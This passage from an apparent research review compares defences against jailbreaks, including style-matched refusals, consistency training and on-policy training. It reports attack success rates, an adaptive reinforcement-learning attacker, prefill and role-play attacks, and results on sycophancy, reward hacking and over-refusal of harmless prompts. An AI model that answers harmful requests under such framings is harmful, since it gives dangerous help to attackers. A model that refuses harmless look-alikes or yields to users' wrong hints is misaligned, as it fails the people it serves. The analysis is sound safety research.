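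SafeStyle was also tested on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Without a defence, the model's ASR rose by only 6.3 points after training on news stories and 1.3 points after training on legal documents, so there was little damage to prevent. With SafeStyle, ASR fell by 0.7 and 0.4 points respectively. Limiting the first tokens worked equally well on legal documents. The paper gives only changes in ASR for this model, not its starting level, so the small rises might mean that the model resisted the damage or that it already answered many harmful requests before fine-tuning.

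### Styles absent from training

An attacker can use a style that the developer didn't train on. For Llama models trained on news stories or legal documents, Xiao and colleagues report the average change in ASR over all six styles and conclude that SafeStyle is robust even to unseen ones. But the average includes the trained style, and SafeStyle and ordinary refusals differ by only 0.6 points in both cases.

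Subtracting the trained style's result, which the main experiments give, leaves an estimate for the other five. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over six styles and $\Delta_{\text{trained}}$ is the change for the trained one, then

$$\bar\Delta_{\text{unseen}}=\frac{6\bar\Delta-\Delta_{\text{trained}}}{5}$$

| Training style | Refusals | Average of six styles | Trained style | Implied average of other five |
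|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Ordinary | −1.0 | +4.5 | −2.1 |
| News | SafeStyle | −1.6 | −8.2 | −0.3 |
| Legal | Ordinary | −0.9 | +9.6 | −3.0 |
| Legal | SafeStyle | −1.5 | −8.6 | −0.1 |

On these figures, nearly all of SafeStyle's improvement was on the trained style, and ordinary refusals did slightly better on the other five. This is plausible because ordinary refusals are more varied. However, the same calculation for undefended news training implies that the ASR on the other styles fell by 4.9 points, which conflicts with the earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning raises the ASR across styles. The two sets of results may come from different training runs, which would make the subtraction unreliable. Either way, there is no good evidence that SafeStyle protects against held-out styles better than ordinary refusals do. A developer could include both kinds of refusal.

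### Whether SafeStyle causes over-refusal

Xiao and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. They used XSTest, but only its unsafe prompts. Their quality score comes from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions that mostly don't resemble harmful requests, so a model could refuse many harmless requests that do resemble them without lowering its score much.

When Bianchi and colleagues added 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval went from 30.2% to 33.0%, a difference within the margin of error. But the same model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts.

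SafeStyle should carry less risk than that, because refusals make up 0.5% of its data instead of 9%. Its harmless instructions are also in the same style as its refusals, whereas WildJailbreak-trained models refused a style outright when their data lacked harmless prompts in that style. A model trained with SafeStyle on poems is therefore unlikely to start refusing poems in general. But the harmless instructions were not chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the model might still refuse a poem about killing weeds.

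Results for similar methods give some reason to worry about over-refusal. Models trained with Eiras and colleagues' paraphrased refusals typically refused more of 50 harmless XSTest prompts than models trained with other safety data, though always fewer than the 78% that the original Llama 2 model refused. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusing Intent, Not Form* that ordinary refusal training raised Qwen2.5-7B's over-refusal on the hard subset of OR-Bench from 25.7% to 78.9%. One of their own methods, which puts harmful and harmless requests into the same disguises, reduced it to 17.4%.

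Ordinary refusals may also make a model worse at harmless requests that don't mention news, if it learns to answer news requests and refuse everything else. After news training, Llama's quality score on the original AlpacaEval instructions rose by 7.4 points with no defence and 7.1 with SafeStyle, but by only 2.0 with ordinary refusals. Extra refusals could explain that gap, although the score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a poor answer. After legal training, ordinary refusals again did worse than SafeStyle but better than no defence, which fits this explanation less well.

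### From output styles to emotional tones

SafeStyle is mainly a way to keep a model safe while someone fine-tunes it for another purpose, but a developer facing tone-based jailbreaks usually has a model that is already vulnerable. The results for Shakespearean English are the most relevant to that situation, because the original Qwen and Llama models often gave harmful answers in that style. SafeStyle reduced their ASR by 50.5 and 34.0 points respectively, compared with 13.7 and 6.9 for ordinary refusals. Refusal examples matched to the style can therefore repair an existing weakness, at least when the developer knows the style.

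But even Shakespearean English is a style the user requests for the answer. A frightened user's own message is written differently, and the user may want an ordinary reply. Fear is also harder to extract from a dataset than a request for a list. It may show in the grammar or run through a whole message, so ten common two-word sequences could easily miss it. Adapting SafeStyle to tone would probably require labelling entire messages by tone and rewriting whole refusal examples to match.

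The method would best suit harmless training data that is already emotional. A company that fine-tunes a model on messages to a helpline may be teaching it that distressed people should always get an answer. Adding 50 examples in which the model refuses a harmful request written in distress would take little work. To test whether matching the style helped, the company could train a second model with 50 neutrally worded refusal examples instead. It could then compare the two models on harmful requests in several tones, including some absent from the training data, and on distressed but harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

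## Consistency training: answering as if the framing were absent

Consistency training takes the target answer from the model itself, whereas SafeStyle still needs refusals that someone has written or collected. If a model refuses a harmful request asked plainly but answers it as part of a role-play, training only has to make it respond to the role-play as it already does to the plain request.

### Invariance as a training target

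A model is invariant to a framing if adding the framing makes no difference to its answers. If $x$ is a plain prompt and $s(x)$ is the same prompt in another style or inside a wrapper (extra text around the request), full invariance means

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid s(x))=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\qquad\text{for every answer } y$$

Training can only approximate this, so each method reduces some measure of the difference between the two sides. Jailbreaks are one failure of invariance, and *Position* (2026) treats sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, as another. It proposes penalising a model for giving different answers to prompts that differ only in the user's opinion.

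A model that helps with every harmful request also satisfies the equation. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The training generally suppressed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model with attacks afterwards.

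The equation does not depend on whether $x$ is harmful, so in principle one procedure can teach a model both to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones, whatever their tone. The main jailbreak experiments applied it only to harmful requests.

### Matching outputs or internal states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of the idea at Google DeepMind. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had developed against sycophancy, matches outputs. The model first answers the plain prompt, and the developer then fine-tunes it to give that same answer to the wrapped prompt. With $\theta_0$ for the parameters before training, the loss is

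$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi_\theta\big(y_t\mid s(x),\,y_{<t}\big)\Big],\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$$

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, except that the answer $y$ comes from one prompt and the model has to predict it from another. For a frightened question about a wine stain, the target would be the answer the model gave when a customer asked the same question calmly.

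Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches internal states. For each token, a language model keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. ACT records these vectors while the original model reads the plain prompt and trains the model to reproduce them when it reads the wrapped one. If $h_{\theta,l,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and token $t$, the loss is

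$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{l,t}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,l,t}(s(x))-h_{\theta_0,l,t}(x)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The average covers all layers and the tokens that both versions share at the end of the prompt. The recorded states stay fixed, so training can't lower the loss by changing how the model processes the plain prompt. ACT training doesn't use any answers.

A test without training suggested that this might work. Irpan and colleagues gave a small model, Gemma 2 2B, questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. When they copied in the activations from the plain prompt, the model avoided the suggestion 86% of the time instead of 49%. Copying them at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%. Training on every token position was unstable, so ACT uses only the ending that the two prompts share. This makes it less effective against jailbreaks that add text after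 the request, because the prompts may then share little more than an end marker.

Both methods also avoid relying on old refusals, so if a developer changes what the model should refuse, or how politely, newly generated training pairs will reflect the change. Irpan and colleagues also expected that training on a weaker model's answers would damage a newer model, and their sycophancy experiments supported this. Training on answers from GPT-3.5 cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT. Their jailbreak experiments gave the idea less support.

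### BCT and ACT on Gemini 2.5 Flash

For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests from HarmBench in role-play, in text added before or after the request, and in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. They measured attack success on ClearHarm, another set of harmful requests, and on jailbreak attempts from WildGuardTest, a human-labelled collection. They measured over-refusal on XSTest and on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts written in adversarial styles.

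The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, with its reasoning turned off. "Preference training" teaches the model to prefer its answer to the plain prompt over its answer to the wrapped prompt, and "older model's answers" means fine-tuning on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
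|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Averaged over the two tests of each kind, the untrained model had an ASR of 57.5% and answered 93.8% of the harmless prompts. BCT reduced these figures to 5.7% and 75.5%, and ACT reduced them to 38.1% and 88.3%. BCT therefore cut successful attacks by about 90% but roughly quadrupled refusals of harmless look-alikes.

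The size of that over-refusal is uncertain because the tests were small, with 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. After BCT, the model answered ten fewer XSTest prompts, but the confidence intervals before and after training overlap. It answered about 26 fewer WildJailbreak prompts, a drop too large to put down to chance. WildJailbreak is also the more relevant test for tone, because its harmless prompts borrow the style of jailbreaks. The judge adds some error. In a sample chosen to be hard, Irpan and colleagues agreed with 79% of its decisions about whether a model had refused a harmless prompt and 91% of its decisions about harmful answers.

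Irpan and colleagues say they left out harmless training examples on purpose, to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that mixing in suitable ones would fix the over-refusal. The WildJailbreak experiments make this plausible, since adding harmless prompts in adversarial styles almost eliminated the same problem. But those experiments used a different kind of training on an older model, and Irpan and colleagues didn't test the remedy with BCT. They picked each model for its balance of safety and helpfulness on separate validation prompts, and the over-refusal also depends on that choice, because some milder BCT runs blocked fewer attacks but refused fewer harmless requests.

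BCT caused much less over-refusal on the four open Gemma models tested than on Gemini. The average share of harmless prompts answered fell by between 2.5 and 4.6 points, while the average ASR fell by at least 37 points on every model. For Gemma 3 27B, the ASR on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0%, and the share of XSTest prompts answered stayed at 93.0%. BCT therefore doesn't always cause heavy over-refusal, although the experiments don't explain why Gemini and the Gemma models differed.

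ACT's results were less consistent. It cut the average ASR by 27 and 39 points on the two Gemma 2 models but by only 12 and 18 on the two Gemma 3 models, with almost no over-refusal on any of them. Irpan and colleagues speculate that a model trained with ACT is usually right when it judges a prompt unsafe but misses many unsafe prompts. They also found that BCT pushed the internal states for plain and wrapped prompts further apart, so the two methods seem to change the model in different ways. Combining them gave about the same result as BCT alone (6.6% ASR and 75.7% of harmless prompts answered).

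Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU after BCT against jailbreaks, compared with 90.3% for the untrained model in the sycophancy experiments, so BCT may have lowered its score by about five points. The same comparison shows no loss for the two Gemma 3 models. Irpan and colleagues compare Gemini's 85.4% only with the 84.9% it scored after training on the older model's answers.

Irpan and colleagues tested both jailbreaks seen in training and new ones but reported a single rate for the two, so the 2.9% is not a rate for held-out styles alone. In a shorter account of the work, they recommend BCT overall because it keeps the training process simple.

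### Letting the model answer the wrapped prompt

BCT trains a model on text that it would write for the plain prompt but is unlikely to write for the wrapped one. It also never lets the model see how its own response to the wrapped prompt goes wrong. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed this. Their method, on-policy consistency training, repeats three steps:

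1. The student, which is the model in training, reads the wrapped prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the plain prompt and gives the probability that it would have written each token of that answer.
3. Training makes the student less likely to write tokens that it favours more than the teacher does, and more likely to write tokens that the teacher favours more.

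With $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the gap at each token is

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,s(x)\big)-\log\pi_T\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x\big),\qquad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s(x))$$

Suppose the student's answer to a role-play can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry", and it gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The teacher, which sees the plain harmful request, gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The gap is $\log(0.6/0.01)\approx 4.1$ for "Sure" and $\log(0.4/0.99)\approx -0.9$ for "Sorry". Weighted by how often the student writes each word, the average is

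$$0.6\times 4.1+0.4\times(-0.9)\approx 2.1$$

This average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the student and the teacher give every token the same probability. Once the student is as likely as the teacher to open with "Sorry", training stops adjusting that probability. BCT, by contrast, keeps training the model towards one particular refusal even if the model would already refuse in different words.

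The teacher's predictions also depend on the student's earlier tokens, which may limit the method. If the student has already written several sentences of a harmful answer, the teacher may assign high probability to continuing it, so most of the correction probably falls on the first few words.

On-policy training takes more compute because the student model has to generate new answers throughout. Training three models against jailbreaks took Han and colleagues about 16 hours, compared with about 20 minutes for BCT.

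### An attacker that adapts to the defence

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests, each wrapped in a single role-play or scenario jailbreak, and tested them on 100 others. Before this training, the models' attack success rates (ASR) were between 32% and 38%. Both methods reduced ASR to close to zero, so this test is of little use for comparing them.

They then trained a separate adaptive attacker against each defended model. Each attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for drawing harmful answers. It could read the target's reply and its score, then revise its prompt. It had eight sessions of up to five rounds for each of 83 requests that were not used to train the attacker or the defences. One harmful answer in those 40 possible tries counted as a success.

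Han and colleagues give conflicting figures for BCT in this test. According to their abstract, BCT withstands 87% of attacks on average, but according to their introduction, the attacker succeeds on 87% of requests. Their results section gives an average ASR of 5%. The table here uses the per-model rates from their appendix, which come with confidence intervals and correspond to whole numbers of requests (14, 10 and 0 out of 83 for BCT). The average ASR for BCT from these rates is 9.6%.

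| Model | Training | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% |
| | BCT | 0.0% | 16.9% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% |
| | BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% |
| | BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | On-policy | 1.1% | 0.0% |

On-policy training protected the Qwen models clearly better than BCT did. Against all three models that had on-policy training, the attacker succeeded on one request out of 249.

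Some of the difference between the two columns could come from the number of tries alone. If every request were equally hard and the tries were independent, an ASR of 16.9% in 40 tries would mean a success rate per try of

$$p=1-(1-0.169)^{1/40}\approx 0.46\%$$

At that rate, about a hundred single attempts would have a 64% chance of all failing. BCT's 0% against fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B is therefore compatible with its 16.9% against the adaptive attacker, even if the attacker had learned nothing about the defence. A developer who ran only the fixed test could have believed the model was immune.

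A judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how convincing it was and from 1 to 5 for how specific it was. An attack succeeded only if the model didn't refuse and the two ratings added up to at least 8. This rule was fairly lenient towards the models, because a harmful answer rated 4 and 3 counted as a failed attack, so these success rates may be lower than a simpler judge would give.

The attacker was also limited, because it was a small model and its examples of successful attacks came from the same kind of role-play that the defended models had trained on. The test shows that the defences carried over to new requests and new versions of a familiar kind of jailbreak, but it did not measure how they would perform against a held-out style, such as an emotional tone. Still, no other defence covered so far did this well against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. A new search against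 Rainbow Teaming's retrained model, for instance, still had an ASR of 39%.

### What the training cost in ability

Han and colleagues measured capability loss with three tests. GPQA-Diamond has difficult multiple-choice science questions, MATH-500 has mathematics problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer.

| Model | Training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
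|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | On-policy | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | On-policy | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | On-policy | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

After BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored only 3.5% on four-option questions. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model mostly failed to give a usable answer. For the same reason, its perfect record against the adaptive attacker is weak evidence of robustness. Han and colleagues say that BCT made this model refuse far too much, but they give no over-refusal rate for any model after jailbreak training, which is a serious gap because neither attack test would reveal over-refusal.

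The collapse may have more to do with how Han and colleagues ran BCT than with the method itself. They made between five and nine passes over about 100 examples, all of them refusals, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one pass over roughly a thousand and saw no comparable damage. A formatting fault could also be the cause. In the sycophancy experiments, some of gpt-oss-20b's training answers had lost their reasoning section. This taught the model to skip reasoning, and it collapsed until Han and colleagues removed those answers. They don't mention checking the jailbreak data for the same fault.

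On-policy training did less damage, but the damage was not "minimal", as the paper's title claims. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics, and all three models lost 8 to 16 points in instruction following. Losses of that size would matter in ordinary use. The training included no ordinary requests, which might have preserved these skills, so adding some would be an obvious next experiment.

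In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for training on a model's own attempts. They argue that safety training often weakens reasoning because the example answers come from people, other models or a fixed set of earlier outputs, and so differ from what the model would currently write. The results for gpt-oss-20b fit this account well, but those for Qwen3-8B fit it less well because its performance in mathematics fell almost as much with on-policy training as with BCT.

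### A comparison in which BCT barely worked

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested BCT on five open models and found almost no effect on jailbreaks. Average ASR rose from 35% to 36% on ClearHarm, stayed at 23% on JBB-Behaviors, and rose from 23% to 25% on held-out requests from WildJailbreak. For Gemma 3 27B, one of the five models, the ClearHarm rate went from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues had cut it by 65 points on the same model.

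Gautam and colleagues had less training data, with between 65 and 175 suitable requests per model, and updated only small add-on matrices instead of the attention layers' full parameters. Neither difference fully explains their weak effect, because Han and colleagues also trained small add-ons on only 100 requests and got a strong effect, though with larger add-ons and sometimes with a large loss of ability. Gautam and colleagues report almost no capability loss, which is unsurprising because their training hardly changed the model's response to jailbreaks. The three studies suggest that BCT's results depend heavily on its settings, and that a developer can't assume that the benefit or capability loss from someone else's experiment will carry over to their own model.

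Gautam and colleagues also introduced a method that matches attention patterns, so that the model draws on the same parts of the request with and without the wrapper. It lowered the average ASR to 27% on ClearHarm and 16% on JBB-Behaviors. But Qwen3-4B's ASR rose from 6% to 27% on ClearHarm and from 2% to 22% on JBB-Behaviors, so a defence that helps a vulnerable model can evidently weaken one that was already robust. It is unclear from the paper how well ACT works on jailbreaks, because one table gives ASRs for it while the caption of another states that ACT was not tested on them.

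Two of their other experiments show where matching internal states fails. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. This leaves the prompt and the model's internal states while reading it unchanged, so ACT has nothing to correct. BCT works on the answer, and it removed the attack's entire effect on both models tested. Gautam and colleagues conclude that developers should match internal states when a wrapper surrounds an otherwise unchanged request, and outputs when the problem develops over an answer or conversation.

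The other experiment involves emotion, though in the model's answers rather than the user's prompts. Gemma 3 27B often wrote as if distressed after a user rejected its answers for 20 turns in a row. BCT with calm target answers cut the share of highly distressed replies at the last turn from 62% to zero on ordinary chat prompts and from 89% to zero on puzzles. All three methods that match internal states left the replies about as distressed as before, or more so.

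The training's effect on refusals is unclear. Gautam and colleagues report that a rate on ClearHarm rose from 0.49 to 0.87 after the training, but they label it the attack success rate in one table and the refusal rate in another. The training therefore either nearly doubled the number of successful attacks or prevented most of them. A developer who wants a model to stay calm and cooperative with upset users should check which happens, since the model could also learn to cooperate with harmful requests.

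In the same calm-trained model, consistency generalised only narrowly. Gautam and colleagues gave the model biographical facts about notorious people, which can lead a model to adopt those people's views, and scored its answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. The training raised the average score from 53 to 63 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 78 to 48 when they came after.

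### From wrappers to emotional tone

None of these studies tested a model on harmful requests in different emotional tones. Their wrappers were mainly role-play and other added text, which often change the task as well as the way it is asked. The claim that consistency training would protect against tone-based jailbreaks is therefore an inference.

The case for using consistency training against tone-based jailbreaks is that the answer to the plain prompt is still a sensible reply when only the tone changes. It may not be after a role-play, which can turn a request for instructions into a request for a story. The sycophancy experiments are also closer to tone than the jailbreak ones in one respect, since they add a sentence about the user's opinion and leave the question intact. Han and colleagues tested with 60 phrasings of that sentence, from hesitant to confident, and on-policy training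 cut the average rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%. But a multiple-choice question with a wrong hint is still very different from a plea for help with something dangerous.

The choice of method depends on how the tone enters the prompt. If a statement of distress comes before an unchanged request, as in the prompts of Miao and colleagues, the versions with and without the statement both end with the same request, and ACT can match all of that request. If a language model has rewritten the request freely, the two versions may share only their last few tokens. BCT and on-policy training need no shared words, so they could use both kinds of prompt.

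Finding enough training pairs could be harder. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped. In Panda and Rai's results, the fearful tone turned a refusal into an answer on an average of 9.7% of HarmBench requests, so collecting 830 pairs in that tone would take roughly 8,600 requests. It would take 166,000 on a model that gives harmful answers to only 0.5% of distressed requests, as Qwen3-8B did for Miao and colleagues. A developer could skip the filter, but most of the pairs would then teach a resistant model little new.

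Harmless requests would yield more useful training pairs. Adding distress raised the share that Qwen3-8B didn't really answer by 17 percentage points, so at least 170 of every 1,000 would give a useful pair, with the model's own answer to the calm version as the target. For a model like this, consistency training on tone would mainly reduce over-refusal. It would also supply the emotional harmless examples that were missing from the jailbreak training, without anyone having to write the answers.

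A model that copies the calm answer may leave out reassurance or a question about the person's safety. It might also learn to disregard framing that it should use. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) found that four consistency methods weakened the influence of both correct and incorrect hints.

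## Whether a model trained to ignore cues can still use informative ones

Consistency training teaches a model to ignore a user's tone, which can carry useful information. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How do I stop my phone sharing my location?" A list of settings is a good answer if they ask calmly. But if they add that they are terrified and need to do it tonight, someone they fear may be tracking them. The answer should then also warn them that this person may notice when the location disappears, and perhaps include a helpline number. A model trained to answer the frightened message exactly as it answers the calm one would leave the warning out.

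Fear may be much better evidence of danger here than it is of bad intent. Suppose 2% of the people who ask this question have a stalker, and 60% of those people sound frightened, compared with 3% of everyone else. The chance that a frightened person has a stalker is then

$$\frac{0.02\times 0.6}{0.02\times 0.6+0.98\times 0.03}\approx 29\%$$

The figures are invented, but a needless warning takes the other 71% only a few seconds to read. Tone can therefore justify a warning on far weaker evidence than a refusal would require.

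Some evidence suggests that models answer better when they know the user's situation. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, gave six models sensitive questions about topics such as health and relationships, with and without a profile of the person asking. The profile listed up to ten attributes, including age, mental health and current emotion. Adding the profile raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. But the score partly measured empathy and fit to the user, which are easy to improve with a profile. The profile also stated explicitly what a model would have to infer from tone.

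### Correct hints and wrong hints

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, by Gupta, Zhang and Jin, is the most direct test of how consistency training affects a model's use of informative cues. They used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B", which sometimes named the right option. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching. Rate matching uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted option about as often with the hint as without it.

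To measure the influence of wrong hints, they counted how often a wrong hint made a model switch to the hinted option on questions it had answered correctly on its own. For correct hints, they counted how often the hint corrected the model on questions it had got wrong on its own. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell after training, averaged over six wordings of the hint and four positions in the prompt. The ratio is the drop for correct hints divided by the drop for wrong ones. They would have called a method selective if this ratio was 0.5 or less and the drop for wrong hints was at least 5 points.

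| Method | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong | Ratio | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 38.4 | 30.4 | 1.26 | 14.6 | 4.1 | 3.55 |
| ACT | 30.9 | 25.2 | 1.23 | 24.7 | 18.6 | 1.33 |
| Attention matching | 28.0 | 21.2 | 1.32 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 1.36 |
| Rate matching | 41.6 | 37.7 | 1.10 | 47.3 | 38.0 | 1.24 |

No method came close to being selective. The ratio of 3.55 for BCT on Llama is an exception only because its denominator is small, since BCT reduced the influence of wrong hints there by just 4.1 points. That drop is smaller than its standard deviation across three training runs (5.5 points).

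The other ratios slightly exaggerate how much influence correct hints lost, because the untrained models followed correct hints more often than wrong ones, so that rate had more room to drop. As a proportion of the original rate, the drop for correct hints was between 0.84 and 1.06 times the drop for wrong ones, again excluding BCT on Llama.

The two rates also come from different questions, and a model may be easier to sway on questions it can't answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave both kinds of hint on the same questions, which the model got wrong without a hint both before and after training. Before training, the models followed 58–66% of correct hints and 56–59% of wrong ones. After training, they followed 5–24% of correct hints and 4–17% of wrong ones.

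So the untrained models were hardly selective either, and training could not have made them much less selective. It also gave them no reason to become more selective. Only 239 of the 1,213 training hints (20%) named the correct answer, whereas Gemma's own answers to those questions were right 45% of the time and Llama's 53%, so it was reasonable to ignore the hints.

Gupta and colleagues then tried to make BCT selective by changing its target answers. One version used the answer key to keep the model's own answer when it was right and replace a wrong one when the hint was correct. On Gemma, this reduced the loss of correct hints from 38.4 to 24.3 points, but it also removed less of the influence of wrong ones (22.9 points instead of 30.4). The ratio of correct-hint loss to wrong-hint influence removed was still 1.06.

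### Moving the hint

During training, the hint always came before the question. The next table shows how much of the wrong hints' influence each method removed with the hint in that position and at the end of the prompt.

| Method | Gemma, before question | Gemma, end | Llama, before question | Llama, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95.1% | 18.0% | 72.0% | −20.7% |
| ACT | 92.0% | 9.3% | 92.5% | 7.1% |
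| Attention matching | 91.2% | 2.5% | 92.0% | 5.4% |
| Rate matching | 92.4% | 38.2% | 97.3% | 61.5% |

The negative figure means that BCT made Llama more easily misled by hints at the end, which explains BCT's tiny average effect. Rate matching held up best on Llama. Its result on Gemma is overstated, because the model had learned to favour option D and so seemed to resist hints towards any other letter. Under a stricter count that allows for this, rate matching removed only 10% at the end.

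Hints at the end were also more persuasive before training, but that doesn't explain the difference, because among hints that Llama originally followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the influence of those before the answer options and 17% of the influence of those after them. When BCT's training data included hints in all four positions, BCT also worked against hints at the end on both models, although on Llama its benefit against hints at the front was halved. A developer who trains against prompts that open fearfully should therefore also test prompts that end fearfully, and probably train on both.

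After training, hints also still affected answers largely through the few attention heads that earlier work had identified. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they had without the hint, which corrected 60–91% of the errors that hints still caused, compared with 82% on the original Gemma and 65% on the original Llama. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. ACT and attention matching mostly changed earlier layers, so they seem to have reduced how much of the hint's influence reaches these heads without removing the heads' ability to pass it on.

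A surviving mechanism might recover during later training. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the consistency-trained models on harmless instructions, all of them followed hints more often, but so did models without consistency training. On Gemma, this general effect could explain all of the defences' losses. It is also unclear whether tone has a comparable mechanism, since a frightened tone contains no answer for the heads to pass on.

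### Training a model to accept good arguments

Training can improve both resistance and openness if it rewards both. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two models argue over trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies. Some tried to persuade by logic, emotional appeal or claims of expertise, and others gave in or held firm. This produced a branching tree of conversations, in which each reply $y$ received the score

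$$s(y)=\mathrm{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'\in\mathrm{children}(y)}s(y')$$

where $\mathrm{correct}(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A correct reply that leads to two more correct replies scores 3, for example, while an alternative that gives in and leads to only one scores 1. Preference training then favoured the higher-scoring alternative. The balanced version used equal numbers of cases where the model should hold firm and where it should change its mind. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were:

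| Training | Right answer after a wrong argument | Right answer after a correct argument |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training the large model only to resist wrong arguments left it almost unable to accept corrections. The training also did not make it better at resisting those arguments, though it did help two smaller models. In some runs, the large model started refusing to answer questions at all.

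The balanced model seems to have learned to judge the answer rather than how someone argued for it. In an analysis of the 8-billion-parameter version, the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. How confident each side sounded had no significant effect. This is reassuring for a defence against manipulative tone, but it also means the model had not learned to use the way someone argues as evidence.

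Balanced training doesn't always work. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user merely insisted they were wrong, and to correct wrong answers when given evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B on only the first goal cut unjustified switching by 32.9 points, but also cut justified corrections by about 50 points. Training on both goals fixed this case, but across all four models and four datasets it failed to improve both together in 7 of 16 combinations.

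The same link appears in much stronger models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%, although half of the suggestions were correct. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates.

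Another approach is to make hints uninformative during training. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with claims about what most people believe, half of them right and half wrong. They report that Qwen3-4B's accuracy under misleading hints rose from 70.1% to 83.3% and that performance held up when the hint was right. This still trains the model to ignore the hint. In their validation results, a correct hint raised the original model's accuracy from 66.2% to 71.3%. The trained model scored 80.8% without a hint and 78.3% with a correct one, so it reasoned better but no longer gained from the hint.

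Yang and Yeung (2026) found in *Resist, Update, Reject* that preference training can teach a model to weigh a source if the training data shows how reliable the source is. Their model followed a stated reliability figure even when it conflicted with the source's prestige, but it could use reliability only when the text stated it. A frightened user's message comes with no such figure, so training a model to weigh fear would need examples labelled with the user's actual situation.

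### Copying faults from the plain answer

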